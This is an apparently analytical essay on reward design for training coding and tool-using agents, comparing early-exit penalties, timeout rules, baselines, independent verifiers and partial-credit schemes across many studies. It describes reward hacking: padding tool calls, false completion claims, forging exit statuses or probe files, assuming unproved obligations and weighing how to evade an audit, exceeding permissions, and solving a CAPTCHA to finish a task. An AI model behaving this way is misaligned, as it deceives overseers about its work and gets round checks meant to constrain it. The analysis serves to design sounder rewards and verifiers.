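An agent can avoid the early-exit penalty with filler, rereading the same file until it reaches the minimum number of calls and then submitting the untouched program. This scores 0, which is 0.1 better than an immediate exit and the same as an honest failure. Honest work still scores higher on average, but only because it sometimes succeeds. In a group with one filler episode and three honest attempts, all three honest attempts fail about 73% of the time. All four episodes then score 0, so the outcome reward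 doesn't favor the honest ones. The tool-error penalty may even slightly favor filler, since real debugging produces errors and rereading a file doesn't.

The task filter is therefore an important part of the defence. On a task the agent can never solve, filler and honest work would earn the same reward in every group. Poolside removes the tasks its starting model never solved, so honest work begins with some advantage on the rest. But Poolside also favours harder tasks, where groups without a success are common and the advantage appears slowly.

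Flooding does worse, because an agent that emits broken calls until the end scores −0.1 and may also be penalized for each broken step. If the agent makes its last call valid and runs out of time, the episode's reward rises to 0, but any penalties for the broken steps remain. Rereading a file avoids those penalties, so an agent trying to fail with the smallest penalty has no reason to flood.

The chain has no direct defence against skipped prerequisites. The minimum applies to the number of tool calls, regardless of what they do, so five file reads satisfy it as well as four reads and a test run. Because the reward has no per-step penalty, the agent benefits from running the tests if doing so raises the chance of success at all. But it still earns nothing for an identity check that doesn't affect the result.

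Poolside mentions another check that could cover some of these cases. It found that without special training in following instructions, over half of agentic tasks earned zero, before any coding work was evaluated, because the model broke rules in its system message (the developer's standing instructions). Poolside doesn't list this check among the four or explain how it relates to them. If a system message required a test run, the check could in principle make that prerequisite a condition for reward.

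### When time runs out

Under Laguna's rules, an agent that runs out of time scores 0, even if it has made a correct repair but not submitted it. A wrong submission also scores 0, while a parsing error or an early exit scores below 0. An agent close to the limit should therefore submit whatever it has.

The limit can also make it sensible to stop too early. Suppose the current repair has a 20% chance of passing. More work would raise this to 60%, but there is a 70% chance that time runs out first. Submitting immediately is worth 0.2, while continuing is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If a longer limit reduces the chance of running out of time to 20%, continuing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

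Other developers judge the unfinished work or remove it from training. When an episode reaches a limit, Song and colleagues submit the program in its current state and give a reward of 0.5 if it passes the tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, also gives 0.5 for a task solved in an episode that hits a limit. In the example with the short limit, this rule adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 to the value of continuing, provided the repair is no worse when time runs out. That raises the value to 0.25 and makes continuing the better choice. *DeepSWE Preview*, another coding agent, masks episodes that reach the maximum context length, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers penalize exceeding the turn limit to discourage very long episodes and failure to finish.

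| Training system | Solved but not submitted | Not solved at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna | 0 | 0 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 |
| *FrogNano* | 0.5 | 0 |
| *DeepSWE Preview* | Masked | Masked |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Penalty of unpublished size | Penalty of unpublished size |

Song and colleagues give the strongest evidence that this choice matters. When they used the *DeepSWE Preview* approach, which gives zero reward to episodes that hit a limit and masks them, the average reward fell until training collapsed. With their half-credit rule, the reward grew steadily. They suggest that masking worked for *DeepSWE Preview* because it started without their preliminary training on long examples and used easier tasks. The comparison changes both the masking and the reward, so it doesn't show how an unmasked zero, as in Laguna, would have performed. There is still reason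 to be careful with zeros, because the agent had already fixed the bug in about a quarter of the episodes that hit a limit.

*FrogNano* also shows how to discourage long episodes without encouraging the agent to quit. A successful episode earns a reward of 1 if it stays within a set number of tokens, and beyond that the reward falls with the logarithm of the length. Failures score 0 at any length, so a struggling agent loses nothing by continuing, whereas a flat penalty per step would reduce its reward with every further attempt.

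In a small outside test, Laguna XS.2 more often reached the turn limit without success than quit early. Kiskemper, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-conditioned environments for terminal-agent meta-control*, ran the released model on 100 shell tasks with a limit of 40 turns. It solved 28. It reached the limit with no reward in 21 runs and stopped within the first three turns in only four. In one of the runs that reached the limit, the model issued the same 1,420-character command for the last six turns while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it would try a different approach.

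This pattern fits a reward that penalizes early exits but not timeouts, although the test can't establish the cause. The team built the test during a hackathon, and infrastructure problems affected 22 runs. Its step limit was also much lower than the 500 in Poolside's own evaluations, so some runs might have succeeded with more steps.

### How episode length changes the advantage

Poolside doesn't compare each attempt with a plain average of the others. It uses a *length-weighted leave-one-out baseline*, in which each of the other attempts counts in proportion to the number of tokens the model wrote. If attempt j has reward r_j and w_j tokens, the baseline and advantage for attempt i are

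b_i = Σ w_j r_j / Σ w_j, summing over every j except i

A_i = r_i − b_i

The table below applies this formula to a hypothetical group of four attempts, not to results reported by Poolside. One attempt succeeds, two fail without taking a shortcut, and one exits early. The last column shows the advantage calculated with a plain leave-one-out average, which Song and colleagues use.

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Weighted baseline | Advantage | Advantage with a plain average |
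|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,000 | 1 | −0.003 | +1.003 | +1.033 |
| Long failure | 2,000 | 0 | 0.642 | −0.642 | −0.300 |
| Short failure | 1,000 | 0 | 0.485 | −0.485 | −0.300 |
| Early exit | 100 | −0.1 | 0.400 | −0.500 | −0.433 |

With the weighted baseline, training penalizes each token of the long failure more than each token of the early exit, even though the early exit has the lower reward. This happens because each attempt's baseline is calculated only from the other attempts. For the long failure, the success supplies 2,000 of the other attempts' 3,100 tokens. For the early exit, it supplies 2,000 of 5,000, so it has less influence and the baseline is lower. With the plain average, training penalizes the early exit's tokens most.

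Laguna still penalizes quitting relative to failing honestly. If the attempt that exited early had instead been a third honest failure, its baseline would still be 0.4, because the baseline depends only on the other three attempts. Its advantage would be −0.4 instead of −0.5. As long as attempts are independent, an early exit therefore averages 0.1 less than an honest failure over many groups, whatever the attempts' lengths. Even in this group, the three attempts that continued have an average advantage of −0.04, compared with −0.5 for the one that stopped.

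The weighting makes the penalty harder to detect in any one group. The baselines of the three unsuccessful attempts range from 0.40 to 0.64, a spread more than twice the size of the penalty. With a plain average, they range only from 0.30 to 0.33.

If the first attempt also fails, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. Subtracting the baseline leaves the early exit with −0.1 and the honest attempts with between +0.002 and +0.003. The penalty now ranks the exit last and provides a training signal that would otherwise be missing. Most of that signal discourages quitting, because the exit is so short that it barely lowers the baseline for the others. With a plain average as the baseline, each honest attempt would get +0.033.

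Poolside's formula also keeps this penalty small because it doesn't divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as some training methods do. Dividing would turn the exit's disadvantage in the second group into −1.73, as large in magnitude as the +1.73 that the only success in a group of four would receive. A minor rule about the number of calls could then affect training as much as a correct repair.

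*LegalOne* (2026), a paper on training models for legal reasoning, makes a reasonable case for weighting by length, arguing that a plain average penalises long failures too heavily. Its own weighted average includes the attempt being scored, but the argument can also hold for Laguna's version when failures are much longer than successes. Suppose the success has 1,000 tokens, the two honest failures have 4,000 each and the exit still has 100. Weighting changes the advantage of each honest failure from −0.30 to −0.19 and that of the exit from −0.43 to −0.21. The long failures are penalised less, and the exit still ranks last. This example may be closer to real coding work, since Song and colleagues found that their agents' success rate generally fell as episodes grew longer.

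### What the evidence leaves open

Poolside compared its training algorithm with two alternatives and chose it for its final scores and stability. But it doesn't report any runs that leave out the minimum-steps rule, the parsing penalty or the tool-error penalty. It also doesn't report the rate of early exits before and after it tuned the minimum. Laguna M.1 solved 74.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and XS.2 solved 69.9%. The full recipe can therefore produce capable agents, but we can't tell from these scores whether any of the penalties helped.

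Song and colleagues, *FrogNano* and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describe rules that don't set a minimum number of calls, so they don't offer a comparison either. A useful experiment would train the same model with several minimums, including none. It would measure both the success rate and the share of calls that contribute nothing, because padding could eliminate early exits without increasing the agent's real effort.

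Some evidence suggests that the minimum didn't prevent subtler kinds of early stopping. In one run described by Kiskemper and colleagues, XS.2 declared that "the script is complete and working" and stopped without running the check that would have exposed the remaining faults. It had used 33 turns, probably far more than any minimum. Poolside acknowledges that earlier Laguna models would "declare victory" when only some of the tests passed, or abandon an approach shortly before it would have worked.

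Poolside gave Laguna S 2.1 substantially longer timeouts, more tokens per turn and more turns per task, and calls this a likely reason for the model's persistence. This fits the incentives, since higher limits make it less risky to keep working. But Poolside also enlarged the model and changed its training tasks and infrastructure, so the effect of the higher limits is uncertain.

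## Who decides that a task is finished: completion claims and independent checks

Laguna's verifier checks the agent's work after submission, without using the agent's own assessment. Some training environments leave that judgement to the agent. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes a simulated help desk that rewards a customer-support agent when a ticket's status changes from open to resolved. The agent can change the status itself, so it learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem.

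Suppose an honest agent clicks only after fixing the problem, and manages this for 60% of tickets. Its average reward is 0.6, while an agent that always clicks immediately gets 1. Clicking immediately earns a higher reward even without a step cost, and a more skilful honest agent could at best match it. The developer has to reward something that the agent can't set directly, such as whether the customer can log in again.

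Coding environments can have a less visible version of the same flaw. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit status to the operating system, and by convention 0 means success. A test runner returns 0 if every test passes. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and collects the results. If it reads only the exit status, and the agent's code runs in the same process as the tests, that code can end the process with a status of 0 before any test has run. A safer harness counts the individual test results and treats a missing one as a failure.

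### How often agents claim success after failing

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with physical outcomes on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance. The two agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the goal doesn't end an episode, so the agent must decide when it has finished. A separate scorer then judges the result from the logs.

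| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another observation | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge could detect | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The last two rows cover 23 of the tasks. About three-quarters of the completion claims were true, but mainly because the agents usually succeeded. The figures imply that Claude Code completed about 70% of these tasks, and a completion claim raises that estimate only to 74%. For Codex, a claim raises the estimate from about 72% to 78%.

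The agents often had the evidence they needed, since the fresh judge saw only the final images that the agent had already received. For Codex, the judge was also the same underlying model as the agent. These results show that the agents' claims of success are unreliable, but they don't show that the agents were exploiting a reward, because the benchmark didn't reward such claims.

Software agents do this too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. It reports that false success accounts for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, among agents that give an explicit completion signal. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. A minimum number of tool calls, like Laguna's, would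 catch only the shortest of these runs. Language-model judges don't solve the problem either, because they tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, reviewed all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, failed in their subset of Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Thirty-five of the failures ended in a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified each requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a defect in its own test code, and the grader later failed the items the agent had dismissed.

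The review covers one AI model in one harness, but it includes an example of careful checking that went wrong. The agent had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference frame it couldn't see. It wrote its own model of the console to compare against, and its repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design, found no mismatch, and reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same AI model removed the remaining defect and passed.

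*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests testing such reports against the agent's own tool records. This works well for a claim like "I ran the tests", which a reviewer can disprove from the log even if nobody knows whether the repair is correct. It would not have helped with the game console, since the agent did run its comparison and someone had to check the output against the right frame.

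### A score from the environment's own record

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Each task supplies a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. For a function that searches a list for a number, the specification might require that any position the function returns holds that number. A proof checker splits the specification into obligations and tries to prove each one for every possible input. It usually needs annotations, such as a *loop invariant*, a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats.

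In one type of task, the agent gets a correct program without its annotations and has to restore them. In the other, it gets only the specification and writes everything else. The agent has 20 turns and takes one action per turn: run the proof checker, execute the program, audit it for cheating, or submit it. In the second type of task, it can also use a turn to ask a helper model for annotations.

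The environment keeps its own record of the specification, the current program, every result from the proof checker and the best submission so far, and it calculates the score from this record. Anything the agent writes outside its action has no effect, so it gains nothing by claiming that its program is proved. The agent can end the episode with a completion signal, but the signal earns no reward.

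| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of a specification that the agent changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| An obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

The penalty for submitting nothing discourages agents from learning never to submit. Early in training, most submissions scored close to 0, so an agent lost nothing by not submitting. Without the penalty, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first 20 training steps. Ma and colleagues say the penalty ranks submitting nothing above any dishonest submission. By their own numbers, this holds only for submissions that assume obligations, because an agent that changes the specification loses at most 1. This exception does little harm, since an honest submission that proves nothing still scores 0.

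#### Invalid turns

A turn with no valid action uses up one of the 20 turns and lowers the reward by 0.25, up to a cap. Resubmitting an unchanged program also lowers the reward by 0.25. An agent that fills the episode with malformed actions therefore scores below −1.5, whereas it could score 0 by submitting the program it was given. An honest agent that makes two malformed calls and then completes the proof still scores at least 1.5.

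These penalties can make quitting worthwhile on very hard tasks. If an agent gets 10% of its turns wrong, it loses an average of 0.5 over 20 turns. A complete proof earns 3, so without partial credit the agent would need about a 17% chance of success to do better than submitting the original program and stopping. Partial credit lowers this threshold.

#### The best submission

Submitting returns a score and a list of unproved obligations, but it doesn't end the episode. The agent can continue, and the environment keeps its best score. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between submitting and continuing, as Laguna's agents do near the time limit. In the earlier example, with a 70% chance of running out of time, submitting immediately was worth 0.2 and continuing was worth 0.18. Here, submitting and then continuing is worth at least 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

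Keeping the best submission is safe here because a proof covers every input, so an agent that retries until a proof passes has done the task. With a weak test suite, the same rule would let the agent retry until a program passed by luck.

#### Hidden probes

A specification doesn't include the intermediate facts that a proof depends on. For tasks where the agent restores annotations, Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof and use them as *probes*, which are hidden from the agent. In the list search, one probe is that none of the positions examined so far holds the number. The environment inserts this statement into the agent's program and uses the proof checker to determine whether the agent's own annotations are enough to prove it. The agent gets credit for what its annotations establish, regardless of how many it writes.

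If the environment adds the statement as another loop invariant, the proof checker may assume it while checking that the loop preserves it, which makes the probe easier to pass. Programs with deliberately meaningless annotations passed most of the probes inserted this way. When the environment inserted each statement as a separate assertion instead, their pass rate fell to roughly a third of that. The environment also discards any probe that the program satisfies without annotations, since it would give credit for no work. This removed about two-thirds of the probes on DafnyBench, one of the two training benchmarks, and left most tasks with none, so the probes matter mainly on harder tasks.

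Training a 35-billion-parameter model raised the share of new DafnyBench tasks it solved from 67.4% to 76.7% when it wrote only annotations, and from 66.1% to 93.5% when it also wrote the program. These gains reflect the whole design, including the partial credit and, in the second case, the helper model.

### A completion claim that the system can reject

Most computer tasks have no formal specification. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks completion claims without one, for desktop work such as editing spreadsheets. A planner chooses the next subgoal, an actor clicks and types, and a checking module decides whether the subgoal has been met. The system keeps a list of requirements, which all start as pending. Only the checking module can mark a requirement as verified, and it can withdraw that status if later work undoes the result.

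The module looks at screenshots and can run read-only probes, which search a saved file, read spreadsheet cells or check the address in a browser. When the planner declares the task done, the system treats this as a proposal, rechecks any pending requirements and passes the claim to a final auditor.

In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of three annual conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It declared the task done after filling in only 8 of the 21 cities. The auditor checked the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were present. A baseline agent without this check looked up some of the cities correctly but pasted a search query into one cell, left many others blank and ran out of steps.

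The checks often make mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested the checking module on the final claims in 354 runs. It accepted 81% of the tasks that were complete, compared with 67% for a version that saw only screenshots. Its F1 score, which combines the 81% figure with the share of accepted claims that are correct, was 0.76, which implies that about 28% of the claims it accepted were wrong. Some errors came from probes that were out of date or matched something only loosely related to the goal. An agent could also forge a file that a probe looks for.

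The full system raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model from 31.6% to 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. The system also adds planning, memory and error recovery, so the auditor may account for only part of the gain.

### Gates at run time and gates in the reward

StructAgent's auditor is a gate at run time. It gives the agent another chance to finish the spreadsheet but doesn't change the model, so the model is just as likely to claim completion too early on the next task. The gate in the verified-code environment is part of the reward, so training makes unsupported submissions less likely. A developer can use either or both.

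| Gate | Effect on an early claim | Effect on the model | If the developer later removes the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time only | The agent continues | None | Early claims get through |
| Reward only | The episode ends without reward | Early claims become rarer | The learned habit can remain |
| Both | The agent continues, and the reward depends on the final result | Early claims cost little, so they may persist | Early claims may get through |

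The combination in the last row has a weakness. If the only penalty for a rejected claim is a lost turn, the agent can use the auditor to check its progress, claiming completion after every few cells. This is sensible while the auditor is available. Without it, the agent may not be able to tell when the task is finished, much as the game-playing agents that trained with an action mask never learned which moves were valid.

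An agent can also get unfinished work past an unreliable auditor by repeatedly claiming to be done. If the auditor wrongly accepts unfinished work 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, ten claims give the agent a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, each false claim has a positive expected reward unless the penalty for rejection is more than about 0.11. It is safer to let the auditor decide only whether the task stays open, and to have a separate verifier assign the reward.

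A run-time gate also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. openJiuwen prompts the agent to recheck every requirement before finishing. This prompt appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it didn't determine the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues examined. In the game-console task, the agent rechecked its work for seven more turns using the same faulty comparison. StructAgent's auditor, by contrast, opened the spreadsheet and checked the cells.

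*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gives broader evidence for independent checks. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the false success rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% elsewhere. These rates come from different domains, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

### Checking actions without checking the task

A developer might try to replace a final check with checks on each action as it happens. Bai and colleagues checked whether a robot had successfully grasped or placed an object. Their checks agreed with human labels 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements. One version reported failed actions to the agent, and another also retried them automatically, with 60 episodes run for each.

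| | Success rate | Failed episodes | False completion claims | Share of failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.3% | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report failed actions | 73.3% | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The counts derived from the published percentages barely change with the checks, although the percentages in the last column make the checks look mildly helpful. With automatic retries, the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15, but the share fell because there were more failures. Only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. With so few episodes, the small differences could easily be due to chance.

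Results are likely to be weak, partly because errors accumulate across actions. If each placement check is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, three checks are all right only 51% of the time. Even perfect placement checks would miss a plan that puts the wrong object in the right place, leaves out a step or undoes earlier work. In a run on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and wrongly declared the task complete. Checking that each domino was standing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

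Intermediate checks are more useful when they follow from the requirements of the task. In another StructAgent run, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The actor appeared to have exported the image, but the checking module found no such file and kept the subgoal open. The agent then extracted the image in another way. Such checks still depend on a complete list of requirements, because the system won't check a requirement that isn't listed.

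Even a rigorous check can miss the work an agent was asked to do. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues asked agents to repair a real code repository and to prove that a separate program modelling the required behaviour was correct. At their best, the trained agents completed the proof for 88.1% of new tasks, but only 72.5% of their repairs passed the repository's tests. The proof did not cover the repair, so the reward had to score the repair separately.

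### When the agent should stop

When a task is impossible, an agent should stop and explain why, but if a gate accepts only finished work, the agent may get a better score by hiding the obstacle. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites experiments that made tasks infeasible with broken tools, missing files or misleading sources, and found that agents would conceal the problem and report success. An agent may also exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation on hard or impossible tasks, run without production safeguards, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

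At least one task in the verified-code environment had a specification that no program could satisfy. The agent worked this out, then inserted an assumption to complete the proof, and the proof checker reported every obligation proved. The audit caught the assumption and imposed the penalty. On the next turn, the agent considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. The reward did not account for the correct answer, which was that the specification could not be met. An honest agent could earn only partial credit, and one that submitted nothing would lose 1.5.

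Poolside's task filter would probably remove such a task, since the starting model would never solve it. But the agent would then get no practice reporting that a task is impossible.

A run-time gate can also override a justified stop. Li and colleagues describe a web task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a reward of 0. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and finished the task, for a reward of 1. Training on the highest-scoring run would therefore teach the model to get around the test. Li and colleagues recommend giving the agent a way to report that a step needs a person, and using a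 harness that does not override that report.

StructAgent has a separate signal for reporting that a task is impossible, and the system checks that report before accepting it. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single command to end an episode, with a field where the agent states whether it succeeded. The benchmark has 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows how the failed attempts ended for three agents.

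| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| No claim before a limit | 3 | 11 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts here, compared with 70.9% in *RUIBench*. Asking directly about success may have reduced these false claims, but the tasks and controls also differed, and the *RUIBench* agents had a command for giving up. The option to report failure didn't make the three agents overly pessimistic, as they mistakenly reported failure in only 2 of 126 successful attempts.

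Separating the claim from the outcome also lets a developer reward honest reports with less risk of encouraging the agent to quit. Suppose success earns 1, and a final report that matches the verifier's result earns an extra 0.1. An agent that quits immediately and reports failure gets 0.1. An agent that tries, succeeds 20% of the time and judges its own result correctly 70% of the time averages 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.27. At that accuracy, trying earns more unless the chance of success is below 3%. If the developer instead gave the 0.1 only for quitting and reporting failure, quitting would earn more at any chance of success below 10%.

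The bonus still doesn't distinguish an impossible task from one that the agent failed or never attempted. To make that distinction, the developer could train on paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* and base the reward on whether the agent stopped on the right one.

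## Partial credit for unfinished work: six reward functions compared

An independent verifier can establish that a task is unfinished, but the developer still has to decide how much reward unfinished work should get. If it gets none, the agent learns very little from hard tasks, because a group of attempts with equal rewards produces no update. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group about 17% of the time. At a success rate of 5% this rises to 66%, and at 1% to 92%. Rewarding parts of the task gives some of these groups a signal, but it also reduces the extra reward for finishing.

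Partial credit alone doesn't make stopping the better choice. Suppose an agent has done 60% of a task, and further work would complete it 20% of the time and otherwise change nothing. Without partial credit, continuing adds 0.2 to the reward on average. If the finished part already earns 0.6, continuing adds only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. That is still positive, so the agent should continue. But if the remaining steps carry 0.1 in penalties, continuing is worthwhile only without partial credit. A 15% chance of ruining the finished part would also make stopping better under partial credit, since it lowers the reward by 0.09 on average.

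### Paying only for success

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, train customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. Their reward has no partial credit:

r = 1 if the agent completes the task according to its instructions, and 0 otherwise

Other developers reward correct formatting, matching tool names or calls that run without error. Zhao and colleagues argue that such rewards can discourage trial and error, and that an agent rewarded only for the result can't exploit the format or the tool syntax. The second point follows from the formula, which gives no reward for a well-formed call in a failed episode. But they didn't train a comparison model with format rewards, so they couldn't measure how much gaming their design prevented.

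A model can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if it sometimes succeeds early in training. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained their models on about 2,000 example conversations before reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% on a retail benchmark at the start, 58.2% after training on the examples alone, 61.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 67.3% after both. On a function-calling benchmark, its score barely changed after reinforcement learning alone, from 19.6% to 19.3%, but rose to 28.4% after both stages.

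Zhao and colleagues also had to loosen the reward. The original tasks required the agent both to make the right changes and to tell the user certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. They dropped the second requirement because it got in the way of learning correct tool use. Suppose an agent makes the right changes 20% of the time and states the required fact in half of those cases. Requiring both lowers its success rate from 20% to 10% and raises the share of eight-attempt groups with no success from 17% to 43%. Without the second requirement, the agent learns faster but can earn a reward of 1 while leaving the user's question unanswered.

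### Keeping unfinished work below finished work

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, train customer-service agents with tools that sometimes time out, return errors or give wrong data. They pay for unfinished work, up to a limit:

finished: efficiency × repetition

unfinished: 0.3 × (matched actions / required actions) × repetition

The efficiency factor is 1 for up to 12 steps, then falls by 0.02 per additional step to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor is normally 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four or more times.

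Efficiency falls to 0.3 at 47 steps, because 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.3. An unfinished run can earn at most 0.3, so at equal repetition a finished run never scores lower than an unfinished one. Training episodes are limited to 25 steps, where efficiency is still 0.74, so finishing without repetition scores at least 0.44 more than the best unfinished run.

Repeated calls can make a finished run score lower than an unfinished one. A finished run of 33 steps with three identical calls earns 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. An unfinished run that makes every required change, but also an extra one that spoils the result, earns 0.30 if it doesn't repeat calls. The 25-step limit prevents this case, since a finished run with a halved reward earns at least 0.37. But four identical calls reduce a finished run's reward to 0 at any length, so an unfinished run can still score higher.

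The repetition rule may also penalize retries, which the training is partly meant to teach. A call to a working tool returns an explicit error 26% of the time, so the probability of two errors in a row is about 7%. The environment then lets the third call through. An agent that correctly keeps trying has made three identical calls by that point, and it loses half its reward if retries count as repetition. Exempting calls that follow an error would avoid this.

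Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, protect the value of finishing with a fixed bonus instead of a cap. After every turn, they rerun the acceptance checks that decide whether the task is complete. Progress, Φ, is the share of checks passed, counting only those that failed at the start. With R equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

S = R + 0.5 × (Φ at the end − Φ at the start)

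A success scores 1.5 and a failure at most 0.5, so the gap is at least 1. An agent that passes a check and later undoes the work loses the credit. An agent also can't earn the same credit repeatedly, unlike the one in the opening section that ran the tests ten times for 0.05 each.

Even if every finished run scores safely above every unfinished one, the agent may not prefer the strategy most likely to finish. A cautious strategy that always passes 60% of the checks but never completes the task scores 0.3. A risky strategy that either finishes or achieves nothing must succeed more than 20% of the time to score higher. Ma and colleagues prove that their score favours the same strategies as the plain reward when some strategy can always succeed. They acknowledge that on unsolvable tasks the agent trades its chance of success for partial completion.

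Partial credit can also reinforce a false claim of completion when no attempt in the group succeeds. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user wants one alarm moved to 06:00 and two others disabled. The first attempt only reads the list of alarms and scores 0. The second moves the alarm and disables one of the others, scoring 0.33. Both end by declaring the task complete. For each turn, *ProCredit* takes the episode's group-relative advantage and adds a term based on the reward still to come. In a group of just these two attempts, the second attempt's false declaration gets an advantage of about +0.57, so training reinforces it along with the rest of the attempt. If a third attempt completes the whole task, the same declaration gets −1.02.

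### Adding credits and multiplying them

Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, train small models on simulated copies of two Atlassian products, the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. In their most complex scenario, the agent must create a sub-task in Jira and a page in Confluence. The reward adds small credits and subtracts penalties:

| Component | Value |
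|---|---|
| Each of nine correct arguments | +0.10 |
| Reading first, writing and checking afterwards, in each product | up to +0.15 |
| Completing the work in both products | +0.15 |
| Each missing or invalid creation | −0.25 |
| Each duplicate creation or call to a non-existent tool | −0.15 |
| Each call after the sixth | −0.05 |

The total is then *clamped* to between 0 and 1, so any sum below 0 becomes 0 and any sum above 1 becomes 1.

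An agent that reads the two existing records and stops has a sum of −0.5, for the two missing creations, and scores 0. If it then makes ten calls to non-existent tools, the sum falls to −2.3 but the score stays at 0. Flooding therefore doesn't lower the score once the sum is at or below zero. The clamp also hides progress. An agent that gets four of the five Jira arguments right, but sends them in an invalid form and never creates the page, has a sum of 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.1, so it scores the same as the agent that stopped after reading. One advantage of a floor at zero is that a failed attempt can never score worse than doing nothing, so the penalties can't create an inaction trap.

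Capping the reward at 1 weakens both the penalties and the incentive to check the work. The credits add up to 1.35, so a run that earns all of them can incur 0.35 in penalties and still score 1. Checking the new records afterwards adds 0.05 in each product, but an otherwise perfect run already totals 1.25 without the checks, so they don't raise its score. In the example that Vissa and colleagues give of a fully trained agent, it skips both checks and scores 1.00. If the credits were scaled to add up to exactly 1, skipping a check or incurring a penalty would lower an otherwise perfect score.

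A simpler reward in the same study, for moving a ticket to a new status, fails completely. Each tool call earns 0.25 with no penalty for excess calls, so any four calls earn the full reward. One run that called the same tool nine times scored 1.00. Vissa and colleagues report this flaw and exclude the scenario from their main results.

In the other scenarios, training raised the average reward from 0.35 to 1.00 for creating pages, from 0.68 to 1.00 for creating sub-tasks, from 0.52 to 0.95 for labelling pages and from 0.92 to 1.00 for the combined task. Each scenario had only 6 to 12 training prompts, and the study didn't test the models on new ones. The models learned to satisfy the reward, but the study can't show whether they learned the general skill or whether a different reward would have worked better. The exact reward function is also slightly uncertain, because one published run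 of the combined task scored 0.52, which components in multiples of 0.05 can't produce.

#### One wrong name sets correctness to zero

Adding credits lets an agent make up for one error by doing well elsewhere. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, multiplies them instead, in a reward for an assistant that helps financial advisers:

correctness = tool name × coverage × parameter accuracy

The first factor is 0 if the agent calls any tool that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of required tools that the agent called. Suppose an agent invents one tool name, calls three of the four required tools and gets 90% of the parameters right. The product of the three factors is 0 until the agent stops inventing tools, whereas their average would be 0.55 and would rise with better parameters.

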